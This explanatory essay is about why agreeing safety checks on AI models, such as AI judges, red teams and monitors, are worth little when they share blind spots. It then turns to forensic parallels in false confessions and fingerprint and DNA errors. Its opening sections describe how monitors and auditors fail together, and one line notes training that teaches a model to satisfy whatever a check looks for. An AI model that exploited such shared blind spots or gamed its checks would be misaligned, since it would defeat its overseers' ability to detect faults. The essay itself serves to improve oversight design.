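# When AI Safety Checks Agree but Are Not Independent

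## What agreement between checks is worth

A company usually collects several kinds of evidence before deciding that its new AI model is safe enough to release. It runs tests, asks people to attack the model, watches it in trial use and sometimes brings in outside auditors. This sequence of checks is an oversight pipeline. Each check's result is a line of evidence, a separate reason to believe a conclusion. When a second result supports the same conclusion as the first, it corroborates that conclusion. But corroboration is worth little if the second check could not have caught what the first one missed.

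Engineers call stacking imperfect protections defence in depth. AI developers are adopting it, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that its benefit depends on whether the protections fail independently. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still one in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

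Developers do not always know where they fall between those extremes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It lists common-mode failure, in which several layers fail from one cause, among the risks the safety case left open, and suggests that the company produce evidence that its layers of oversight are independent. Forensic scientists encountered this problem earlier, in cases where one piece of evidence had contaminated others that the court counted separately.

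### A small oversight pipeline

Suppose a company has trained a model to write software and wants to let customers run it unattended. The company first runs the model through a test suite of several hundred programming tasks. No one has time to read all the answers, so an AI judge, a language model that grades an AI system's output or conduct, marks each one as acceptable or not. If the model passes, the company concludes that it writes safe code on the kinds of task in the suite.

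Next, a red team spends two weeks trying to get the model to insert a security hole. A red team is a group of people or models assigned to search for ways a system can fail or cause harm. If the team finds nothing, the company concludes that such failures are hard to provoke even deliberately. Finally, the model does real work inside the company for a month under a monitor, a system that watches an AI model's actions, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of trouble. A month without an alarm suggests that the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the tests.

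The three checks test different things, which is a good reason to run all three. But suppose the judge, the red team's attacking software and the monitor all run on the same language model, which does not recognise one kind of insecure code. The judge marks the code acceptable, the red team gets the tested model to write it but does not notice, and the monitor raises no alarm. These checks have a shared blind spot, a class of faults that several checks all miss for a common reason. The company's records show three passes, just as they would if the tested model were sound.

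*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states the general principle that a checker's verdict can depend only on differences the checker can detect. An added monitor therefore improves oversight only if it distinguishes at least one pair of cases that every existing monitor treats as the same. Users get no warning when this condition fails, because a pass from a checker too coarse for the job looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one. The condition determines whether another check can contribute at all, but how much it contributes depends on probabilities.

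### Likelihood ratios and conditional independence

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose sound models always pass a certain test and flawed models pass it one time in ten. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, in favor of the claim that the model is sound. If flawed models passed as often as sound ones, the ratio would be 1, and a pass would be no evidence that the model is sound.

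Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simple when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Forensic experts often report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury, as Mortera and Dawid (2008) explain in *Probability and evidence*. The ratios for several items of evidence can be multiplied together if the items are independent of each other, both given guilt and given innocence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example in which hair found at a crime scene has a ratio of 40 in favour of guilt and a DNA match has a ratio of 200. If the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 1,000, multiplying gives 1/1,000 × 40 × 200, or odds of 8 to 1 for guilt.

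That multiplication is legitimate only if hair colour and DNA profile are conditionally independent. Two results A and B have this property when, for each possible state of the truth T,

P(A and B | T) = P(A | T) × P(B | T)

Two checks are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a model is sound or flawed, one check's result tells us nothing more about the other's. Two competent checks should agree across a mix of sound and flawed models, since both respond to the same fact. The problem arises when flawed models that pass the first check are more likely than other flawed models to pass the second. The second check's likelihood ratio must then be calculated from the probability of passing it given that the model has already passed the first. This ratio can be much smaller than the one the check would have on its own.

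Courts have convicted people after hearing probabilities multiplied as if they were independent. In a 1964 robbery case in Los Angeles, a prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume probabilities for features of the couple whom witnesses had described, including a beard (1 in 10), a moustache (1 in 4) and a yellow convertible (1 in 10). Multiplying all the probabilities gave 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968 because men with beards often have moustaches too. In the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician squared the chance of a single cot death to get 1 in 73 million, even though siblings share genes and a home. Her conviction was also overturned.

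AI assurance work sometimes assumes independence too, but more openly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treated claims as independent when calculating confidence in part of an argument about misuse in cyberattacks. It warned that the results were specific to that argument's structure and suggested looking at arguments with several diverse strands. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby vary the calculation according to how independent and diverse the supporting claims are.

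Two checks may be independent only when the truth is specified exactly. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety-critical program whose test results and logical verification are independent given its precise failure rate and the correctness of its specification. They need not be independent given only that the failure rate is above one in a thousand, because that class includes programs that are slightly too unreliable and programs that are far worse, and the better ones are more likely to pass both checks. "Flawed" is a similarly broad class, so two checks need not be independent given only that a system is flawed.

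### Three checks with one blind spot

To see how much this can matter, suppose that each of the three checks misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, that sound models always pass, and that, before any checking, a new model has a 10% chance of having such a flaw.

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of flaws. If the checks are conditionally independent, all three miss a flaw with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose 5% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all three checks share. Each check still misses 10% of flaws overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the flaws outside the blind spot. If the checks are independent outside the blind spot, all three miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01%, of flaws.

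| Checks passed | All miss a flaw, if independent | All miss a flaw, with blind spot | Chance of a flaw, if independent | Chance of a flaw, with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 0.11% | 0.58% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 0.01% | 0.55% |
| No limit | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0.55% |

After three passes, a flaw is about fifty times more likely with the blind spot than without it, although any single check would look the same in either case. This happens because the flaws that the first check misses are not a representative sample of all flaws. Half of them lie in the blind spot, and among flaws that two checks miss, the share is 95%. The second check would have a likelihood ratio of 10 by itself, but its ratio is only 1.9 when it follows the first. The third check has a ratio of 1.05, so it adds almost no evidence.

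*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) takes this model from reliability engineering and applies it to AI auditors. If γ is the share of flaws in the blind spot and q is each check's chance of missing any other flaw, then k checks all miss a flaw with probability γ + (1 − γ)q^k. Adding checks shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves γ unchanged, so an independent pair, which misses 1% of flaws in the example, beats any number of checks that share the blind spot. Replacing only the third check also has a large effect. If the new check also misses 10% of flaws but does no worse inside the blind spot than outside it, the three together miss about 0.5%, and the chance of a flaw after all three checks pass drops from 0.55% to 0.06%.

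A 5% blind spot is slightly above the upper limit of 4.6% that Ghanem and Al-Bander get for checks that each miss 10% of flaws. Their figure comes from a panel of nine AI judges that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found to be worth about two independent votes. It is only an upper limit because a measured correlation between checkers cannot distinguish faults that all of them are certain to miss from faults that are merely hard for all of them. The judges on that panel were also not auditing anything. If each check had a one-in-ten chance of catching each flaw in the 5% blind spot, ten checks would all miss about 1.7% of flaws instead of 5%. That is still far more than the one in ten billion that independence would give.

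In cryptography, a shared fault can limit how much repeated checks reduce error, even when the fault is too rare for anyone to notice. Software often tests whether a large number is prime by repeating a randomised test, each round of which wrongly accepts a non-prime at most one time in four. Sixty-four rounds should bring the error rate down to 2^−128. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) point out that all the rounds run on one computer, and that a stray memory error can alter the program so that it accepts every number. They estimate the chance of this error at about 2.6 × 10^−13 over a month. After about twenty rounds, a memory error is the more likely cause of a wrong result, and the remaining forty-odd rounds barely reduce the overall error rate.

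### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the table above, further agreement eventually becomes worthless. It can also do harm. In London around the turn of the twentieth century, 22 women who had been defrauded all identified Adolf Beck in line-ups, and the judge called the evidence of identity "absolutely overwhelming". Victoria University of Wellington's *PhD helps us understand juror decision making and wrongful convictions* (2021) describes the case as a classic wrongful imprisonment. After Beck's release, five more women identified him as the culprit in similar crimes.

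Gunn and colleagues calculated how strongly such unanimity indicates guilt. They start with even odds that the suspect is guilty. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, rates they derived from an experiment with simulated crimes. They then allow a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out from the others. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not.

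With these figures, the probability of guilt is 79% after one identification, 91% after two and 94% after three, which is its highest point. It falls to 88% after five unanimous witnesses and 59% after ten, and approaches the initial 50% as more are added. All ten witnesses would pick a guilty suspect from a fair line-up only about once in 700 cases, because witnesses are not that reliable. They would all pick the suspect from a biased line-up about one time in three, whether or not he was guilty. Their agreement is therefore strong enough evidence of bias to outweigh the initial 99 to 1 odds against it, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

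A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also titled *Too good to be true*, objected that the paper contains no data on actual line-ups and that its conclusion probably depends on its assumptions about independence. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, since the 1% and the 90% are guesses and the model allows only perfectly fair line-ups and badly biased ones. The direction of the effect depends on a weaker assumption, that witnesses identify the suspect more often when the line-up is biased (here 90%) than when it is fair and the suspect is guilty (52%). If witnesses at fair line-ups recognised a guilty man 95% of the time, each further identification would raise the probability of guilt.

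The same condition determines what a clean record means for an AI model. In the three-check example, sound models always pass, so unanimity is never suspicious, and confidence levels off without falling. Real checks, however, raise false alarms. If each of fifty independent checks wrongly flags a sound model one time in five, a sound model will pass all fifty only about once in 70,000 attempts. A developer who sees that result should examine the checks before trusting it.

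Safety engineering has a version of this result in which the two lines of evidence are of different kinds. Littlewood and Wright considered the claim that a program fails less than once in a thousand uses. The evidence is a long run of tests, in which an "oracle" decides whether each output is right, and a proof that the program meets its specification. In one of their examples, each line of evidence alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, so each corroborates the other. In another, 10,006 tests without a failure raise confidence to 99.96%, and adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7%. Under the beliefs assumed there, the proof is more likely to succeed if the specification is wrong, so its success raises the probability of a faulty specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%. A faulty specification usually means a faulty oracle, in which case the tests have counted failures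 as successes. Littlewood and Wright found these values by numerical search, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs.

### Two kinds of dependence

A checker can resemble the model whose work it checks, as well as other checkers. Suppose one model writes a program and a second model from the same family reviews it. If both have learned to treat a certain unsafe function as safe, the first will use it and the second will approve it. This resemblance weakens the review even though there is only one checker. The review is weakest on the faults that the first model is likely to make.

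Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the system under audit as the first reviewer of its own work. If the system and its auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 10%, this ranges from 1% if the misses are unrelated to 10% if they coincide completely, which would make the audit redundant. In one of their examples, a company audits an AI purchasing agent with a second agent of the same model family. If 90% of the auditor's misses are shared and internal staff report 60% of what they find, the audit surfaces 5.9% of the detectable faults that the first agent missed. If only 5% of misses are shared, the audit surfaces 52% with the same staff. These figures follow from assumed values and are not measurements of any company, but the ninefold difference between them comes only from the assumed share of common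 misses, since the staff are equally diligent in both cases.

Checkers can depend on each other or on the system they check, and fixing one kind of dependence can leave the other in place. A panel of judges from five vendors may be reasonably diverse even though one judge is closely related to the model it grades. Five judges unrelated to that model may still be near copies of one another. The two kinds of dependence also need different tests. Giving checkers the same set of known faults and comparing what they miss shows whether they resemble each other. To find out whether a checker resembles the system under test, one has to compare the mistakes both make.

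Both kinds of dependence arise through channels, the things through which checks come to share errors:

- Task-irrelevant context, meaning information about a case that an examiner does not need for the assigned comparison or judgment, can push several examiners towards the same answer.
- An earlier verdict can sway a later checker who sees it, so that the second result partly repeats the first.
- A specification, the document that says what a system should do, hands on its mistakes both to the system and to the tests that developers write from it.
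- A prompt that several AI judges receive gives all of them the same criteria and the same omissions.
- Training data that models have in common can leave them with the same gaps and false beliefs, whether they serve as checkers or are under test.
- A training signal, the feedback that rewards or penalises a model during training, can teach the model to produce whatever a check looks for, and a pass on that check then means less.
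- Shared tools and records can hide the same thing from everyone, as when a logging system cuts off long files before any reviewer opens them.

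## False confessions and the evidence that followed them

News of a confession spreads quickly through an investigation. Detectives tell the laboratory, and witnesses hear about it from the police or read it in the newspaper. For most of these people the confession is task-irrelevant. An analyst comparing two hairs, for example, does not need to know what the suspect admitted. If a false confession sways them anyway, the court hears several pieces of evidence that agree only because the confession influenced the rest.

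### The Kogut and Laughman cases

In November 1984 someone raped and murdered 16-year-old Theresa Fusco in New York State. Police interrogated John Kogut for 18 hours, and he confessed to strangling her with a piece of rope. They then searched a van belonging to John Restivo, one of two other men later charged, and found several hairs. Prosecutors told the court that these hairs corroborated the confession, according to *John Kogut*, a case history by the Innocence Project, which uses DNA tests to examine prisoners' claims of innocence. An analyst testified that one hair could have come from Fusco "with a high degree of probability".

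Kogut had in fact spent the evening at his girlfriend's birthday party. Several people there confirmed this at first, but none testified. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on false confessions, reports that these witnesses withdrew their support when they learned that he had confessed. Palo Alto University's *Et tu, friend?*, a summary of an experiment inspired by the case, says only that this may explain why they didn't testify.

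DNA from a swab later excluded all three men. The state's expert witness from the original trials swore that Fusco could not have shed the hairs while she was supposedly in the van, according to the Innocence Project's *Three years later*. At Kogut's retrial in 2005, the judge acquitted him, finding that DNA and other forensic evidence contradicted many parts of his confession. According to the Innocence Project, he had served 19 years by then.

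Barry Laughman, a Pennsylvania man with a low IQ, confessed to raping and murdering an elderly neighbour, and his confession outweighed evidence that should have cleared him. He had type B blood and the rapist had type A, but the state's chemist devised theories to reconcile the two, as Kukucka notes in *Combating Confirmation Bias*. The chemist told the court that one blood type can change into another as a sample disintegrates, which is untrue. Two witnesses told police they had seen the victim alive after the time of death given in the confession. Officers sent them home, saying they "must have seen a ghost", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *False Confessions May Lead to More Errors in Evidence, a Study Shows*. DNA cleared Laughman after 16 years in prison.

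### The exoneration study

Two cases cannot show how often this happens. For *Confessions That Corrupt* (2012), Saul Kassin, Daniel Bogart and Jacqueline Kerner looked for the pattern in the cases of 241 people whom DNA evidence had exonerated. They used the Innocence Project's case files to record which kinds of faulty evidence had appeared in each case. In 59 cases, the defendant or an alleged accomplice had falsely confessed.

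| | Cases with a false confession (59) | Other cases (182) |
|---|---|---|
| More than one type of error | 78% | 47% |
| Forensic error | 63% | 48% |
| Mistaken eyewitness | 29% | 90% |

Of the 59 confession cases, 46 contained at least one other type of error, most often faulty forensic science, followed by mistaken eyewitnesses and lying informants. The confession came first in 30 of those 46. If the order had been random, it would have come first in at most half, or 23.

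These results fit the idea that confessions corrupt other evidence, but they support it less strongly than the first row of the table suggests. Part of the gap in that row comes from how errors were counted. A confession case had more than one type of error if it also contained a forensic error, a mistaken eyewitness or a lying informant. Nine in ten of the other cases already had a mistaken eyewitness, so they needed a different error as their second type. The forensic row is a fairer comparison, but its gap is only 15 percentage points, which is close to what chance could produce with 59 confession cases.

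The eyewitness row shows the opposite pattern, with a third as many false identifications in confession cases. One might expect more if confessions readily produced them. The type of crime probably explains some of the difference, because false confessions are concentrated in murder cases, where the victim cannot identify anyone, whereas surviving rape victims often can. Police with a confession may also have less need to look for an eyewitness. But the type of crime may also affect how much forensic evidence there is, which could partly explain the forensic gap.

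The order of events can also be read in more than one way. Police often question a suspect before the laboratory has finished, so a confession may precede a forensic error without causing it. In the 16 cases where another error came first, that error may have led to the confession, as when a mistaken identification leads police to interrogate an innocent person.

The sample also contains only proven wrongful convictions. It leaves out every case in which a sceptical analyst or a firm alibi witness got the suspect released, so it cannot show how often a false confession corrupts other evidence. It also leaves out true confessions, which may also have influenced analysts and witnesses, though towards the right answer. DNA exonerations are unusual even among wrongful convictions. Kassin and colleagues report that false confessions contributed to nearly 30% of them, whereas 13% of the people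 in a broader American registry of more than 3,600 exonerations had confessed.

Kassin argued that the study greatly understates the problem because case files leave out true evidence that never reached court. If an alibi witness drops out, the study has no error to count. This is plausible, and the Kogut case may be an example, but it cannot be confirmed from the 241 files.

### Three ways a confession could spread

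Kassin, Bogart and Kerner could not tell from the files how the confessions had affected the other evidence, if they had. They suggested three mechanisms:

- Expectation: an analyst who knows that the suspect confessed expects a match, and so sees one in an ambiguous sample.
- Motivation: a witness or analyst who now believes the suspect is guilty wants to help the police convict him.
- Selective investigation: detectives who have a confession look for evidence to support it, perhaps by approaching informants, and stop pursuing other leads.

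The remedy depends on the mechanism. Keeping the confession from an analyst would prevent expectation and motivation from affecting the analysis, but it would not stop a detective who knows about the confession from choosing which samples to send, or from turning away a witness, as officers did in the Laughman case.

### Experiments on witnesses and handwriting

Experiments can show whether knowing about a confession changes people's judgments, because the experimenter decides who hears about it. For *On the Presumption of Evidentiary Independence* (2009), Lisa Hasel and Kassin staged a theft in front of students, then showed them a photo line-up that did not include the thief, so anyone they chose was innocent. Two days later, the experimenters told some of the students that a particular person in the line-up had confessed. Of the students told this, 61% of those who had picked someone else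 changed their identification, and half of those who had picked nobody now chose the person said to have confessed.

This makes such an identification much weaker evidence. In the fair line-ups that Gunn and colleagues modelled, one identification has a likelihood ratio of about 4. If half of all witnesses would pick an innocent man after hearing that he had confessed, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every witness would pick a guilty one. The court already has the confession, so if it treated the identification as separate evidence, it would be counting part of the confession twice.

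Jeff Kukucka and Kassin tested a more technical judgment, handwriting comparison, in *Do Confessions Taint Perceptions of Handwriting Evidence?* (2014). They gave members of the public a summary of a bank robbery and two handwriting samples, one from the robber's note and one from the defendant. Different people had written the two samples. In the first study, participants who read that the defendant had confessed and later retracted the confession were more likely than a control group to conclude wrongly that one person had written both. In the second, participants rated the same samples before and after reading the case summary, and the confession again shifted their ratings towards a match.

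The participants had no police colleagues to please and no career at stake, so expectation is the more likely explanation here. However, they were not handwriting experts, and trained examiners might resist the effect. Kassin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Israeli police polygraph examiners saw more signs of deception in a suspect's charts when they believed the suspect had confessed. This suggests that training does not fully prevent the effect. Researchers have since tested fingerprint and DNA examiners as well.

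### Alibi witnesses who withdraw

A confession can also remove evidence of innocence. In a 2016 experiment by Stéphanie Marion and colleagues, participants spent time in a room with a woman who was secretly working for the experimenters. The experimenters later accused her of stealing money from a nearby office during that time. When they said she denied it, 95% of participants continued to vouch for her, but only 45% did when told she had admitted it aloud and refused to sign a confession.

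The missing alibi is then much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. Suppose no honest person would ever vouch for a guilty suspect. If only 5% of innocent suspects lack an alibi witness, the absence of one has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, in favour of guilt. Once a confession raises that share to 55%, the ratio falls to about 1.8. A jury that doesn't know about the withdrawal may still treat the absence as strong evidence.

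In 2018, Megan Kienzle and Lora Levett tested whether people support a friend's alibi more firmly than a stranger's. Each of 268 students brought a friend to a team-building session. At a second session, the experimenters told each student that either the friend or a stranger was accused of committing a theft during the first. No theft had occurred. Either before or after deciding whether to support the alibi, some students also heard that the suspect had confessed.

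Friends were more willing than strangers to vouch for the suspect and more inclined to think that police had coerced the confession. Yet they were just as likely as strangers to change their decision after hearing about the confession, Palo Alto University reports. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. It was also hard to keep track of other people during the session, so many students may have been unsure where the suspect had been, which would have given them good reason to give weight to the confession.

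The witnesses in all these experiments have a fair defence, because most confessions are probably true and a person who wants to reach the right answer should take them into account. Kienzle and Levett had only innocent suspects, so they could not test whether a confession also leads people to withdraw false alibis for guilty ones. But a court that asks a witness where the suspect was wants to know what the witness remembers, and the court can weigh the confession on its own.

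The damage is harder to undo with memory than with physical evidence. A laboratory can give a fingerprint to a second examiner who knows nothing about the case, but no one can restore a witness's memory to what it was before the police mentioned a confession.

### Details that only the culprit could know

Police and courts often trust a confession because it matches the crime scene. Kassin and colleagues, citing work by the law professor Brandon Garrett, report that 62 of 66 confessions by people whom DNA later exonerated contained accurate details that had never been public. Some of these innocent suspects learned the details from witnesses or local talk, and others from the police, who can accidentally reveal a detail by asking a leading question or showing a photograph.

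Here the dependence arises at an earlier stage, because what investigators found at the scene supplied part of the confession that seems to corroborate it. In Pennsylvania, Bruce Godschalk asked for DNA tests after his conviction for two rapes. An appeals court refused in 1996, partly because his confession contained details not available to the public. Tests cleared him in 2002.

A complete recording would show who mentioned each detail first. Garrett reports in *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015) that only one of the 66 exonerees appears to have had his whole interrogation recorded. That man, Johnny Williams, could say nothing about the crime beyond "I guess I did it".

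False confessions can also seem to confirm one another. Sixteen of the 26 most recent cases in Garrett's collection involved groups in which several people confessed and implicated each other. Three confessions to the same murder may all repeat one theory that detectives put to each suspect in turn, which would make them weaker evidence than three independent confessions.

### Corroboration rules and harmless error

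American courts have long known that people sometimes confess falsely, and they generally do not allow a conviction based only on an out-of-court confession. In federal cases, the Supreme Court's decision in *Opper v. United States* (1954) requires substantial independent evidence that the statement is trustworthy. The rule protects an innocent person only if that evidence is independent. In Kogut's trial, prosecutors could point to hairs that police had found while following up his confession.

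Appeals courts rely on a similar assumption when they decide whether an error at trial was harmless. A conviction can stand even if the judge wrongly let the jury hear a confession, provided the prosecution shows beyond a reasonable doubt that the confession did not contribute to the verdict. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the Supreme Court applied this test to coerced confessions but found that the error in that case was not harmless. Strong evidence from other sources can persuade a court that the confession made no difference. But disregarding the confession does not undo its influence on an eyewitness or a handwriting analyst. Kassin told the Association for Psychological Science that such evidence appears to corroborate the confession but is "not independent at all".

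Judges may also find it hard to ignore a confession even when they try. In an experiment with 132 experienced judges, most recognised that a confession obtained under high pressure was coerced and inadmissible, but those who read about it were still substantially more likely to return a guilty verdict than those whose case included no confession. Independent evidence of innocence does not always prevent a conviction. Garrett found that 19 of the 66 exonerees were convicted even though DNA tests had already excluded them.

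In most cases no court examines the corroboration closely, because about 97% of American convictions come from guilty pleas. In one experiment, defence lawyers considered a hypothetical case with weak evidence. Only 3% recommended accepting a plea offer when the client had not confessed, compared with 39% when there was an admissible confession.

Kassin and colleagues recommend that police record interrogations in full and avoid telling lay witnesses and forensic examiners about confessions. About 30 American states now require recordings for at least some crimes. The experiments support withholding confessions, since participants who did not hear about one made fewer of these errors. The evidence that confessions can distort individual judgments is much stronger than the evidence about how often they do so in real investigations, where detectives also decide which witnesses to believe and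 which samples to test.

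## Fingerprint and DNA examiners who knew the rest of the case

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, because its laboratory had matched his fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings that March. Three FBI examiners agreed on the match, as did an expert the court appointed to check it, but the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the error and recorded in its 2006 report what the examiners knew when they reached their conclusions.

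### Who knew of whose conclusion

The bombs killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and asked other countries for help with the fingerprints on it. At the FBI, Terry Green searched for one of these prints in databases covering more than 47 million people. Mayfield's left index finger, on file since an arrest in his teens, came fourth on a list of 20 candidates.

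When Green declared a match, he knew only the candidate's FBI number and which finger the print came from. Some people later suspected that Mayfield's background had influenced the laboratory, because he was a Muslim who had married an Egyptian immigrant and represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. His background cannot explain the first identification, because the FBI did not yet know about it.

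The Inspector General found that Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were unusually alike. Ten details in the Madrid print matched both men's prints. After finding these, Green began to reason backwards. He used Mayfield's clear print to interpret murky parts of the Madrid print and saw features that were not there. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's at all, but Green decided it came from a separate touch, and his colleagues accepted this.

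FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, verified this one knowing that Green had already declared a match. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, then reviewed their results and agreed without doing a full examination. He later said that his high regard for both men had biased him. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but both said they had too little time to study them properly. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

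The judge who approved the arrest saw none of this. The FBI stated in its affidavit that Massey and Wieners had both verified a "100% identification," although Wieners had not done a complete comparison.

Several members of a panel of outside experts called the verification "tainted" by knowledge of Green's conclusion. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude this. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning, and Kenneth Moses, the court's expert, had made the same mistake without any pressure from FBI colleagues. But Moses was reviewing an identification the FBI had already made, so he probably knew the laboratory's answer. His error is therefore better evidence against pressure from colleagues as the cause than against the expectation of a match.

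It also fits a simpler explanation, that the two prints were similar enough to mislead examiners who did not know one another's conclusions. A search of millions of prints will find the closest wrong candidates as well as any right one, and Daoud's prints were not in the database. All four examiners therefore compared the same unusually deceptive pair, so their errors would not have been independent even if none had known another's answer.

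### What exposed the error

On 13 April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, without having found out why, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid the following week to defend the match. The Spanish examiners presumably knew the FBI's conclusion when they rejected it, so examiners who know an earlier verdict do not always agree with it. They worked for a different organisation and had no colleague's reputation to protect.

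By then the FBI examiners had heard about Mayfield's religion, his client and his contacts with suspected terrorists. Wieners admitted that if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising, the laboratory might have re-examined it more sceptically. The Inspector General concluded that knowing these facts probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match, though the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its examiners mattered more.

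The reasoning had become circular. Agents had investigated Mayfield only because of the fingerprint, and what they learned about him then made the fingerprint harder to doubt. They found nothing that linked him to the attacks and no sign that he had recently been abroad. They considered whether he had travelled under a false name or touched the bag in the United States, rather than counting the lack of evidence against the match.

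Evidence from Spain exposed the error. In April, suspects in the bombings blew themselves up during a police raid near Madrid, and officers searching the site found documents in Daoud's name. His fingerprints were on file because of an immigration violation. In mid-May, Spanish examiners matched his middle finger to the disputed print and his thumb to another print on the bag. They told the FBI on 19 May, the day Moses testified that the disputed print was Mayfield's. Wieners said his "heart sank" when he saw that Daoud's print matched the upper left part of that print, where Mayfield's did not. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

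### Experiments with working examiners

The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and his colleagues used the Mayfield error in an experiment (Dror, Charlton and Peron, 2006). They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each pair was actually one that the same expert had judged to be a match in an earlier case. Only one expert still called it a match, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

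*Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006) describes a second study, which used more ordinary information. Six experts re-examined pairs of prints from their own past cases, believing them to be new. They had originally called half the pairs matches and excluded the other half. Some pairs came with misleading details, such as a confession, and others served as controls. The experts changed six of their 48 decisions, and only two of them were consistent throughout.

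*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) gives the more familiar figure of 17% for how often experts changed their judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The overall rate was six changes in 48 decisions, or 12.5%. The 17% appears to come from four changes among the 24 decisions made with misleading information, which would leave two changes among the 24 made without it. With so few decisions, chance could easily produce that difference. These results are stronger evidence that experts sometimes contradict themselves than that context causes them to.

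DNA analysis has a reputation for being more objective than fingerprint comparison, but mixtures of several people's DNA can be hard to interpret. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used a mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the rapists had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and they denied involvement. The original analysts concluded that one of these men could not be excluded as a contributor to the mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at a government laboratory without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the original analysts.

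If the original analysts had been no different from these 17, they would have had roughly a 6% chance of reaching the conclusion they did. This suggests the story influenced them, but Dror and Hampikian chose the case themselves and did not randomly assign which analysts heard the story. The original analysts may also have differed from the later ones in some other way. Dror and Hampikian say only that the context "appears" to have had an effect, and warn that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework.

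Bias in the DNA analysis would have been unusually serious in this case because state law barred the court from admitting the rapist's testimony without corroboration, and the DNA result supplied it. If his testimony influenced the analysts, it helped produce the evidence used to corroborate it.

The 17 analysts also disagreed with one another, although they worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines. In a separate exercise that Dror and Hampikian describe, laboratories given identical DNA data calculated match statistics ranging from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in a quadrillion. Such disagreement makes each result less reliable, but it does not by itself make the results dependent. If analysts err in different directions for unrelated reasons, a second opinion can still correct the first. Shared context is worse for corroboration because it biases all the analysts in the same direction.

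### Face recognition

Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in line with what one already believes, also affects forensic work beyond fingerprints and DNA. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed its influence. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) cite the review in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, one of two recent experiments on face recognition, a task that police increasingly share with software.

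In the other experiment, Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a photograph of a criminal with three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. None of the three was known to be the criminal. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as looking most like the criminal, at 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.2 for the face with the lowest. Yet they were about equally likely to pick each of the three as the criminal.

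In the second task, the researchers replaced the scores with personal details. One man was said to have committed similar crimes, another to have been in prison at the time, and the third to have served in the military. Participants most often picked the man with the criminal record, although the effect on their similarity ratings was weaker and just missed statistical significance. Random assignment makes it much easier than in the Georgia case to attribute these choices to the added information. However, the participants may not have been paying close attention, as only 14% made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

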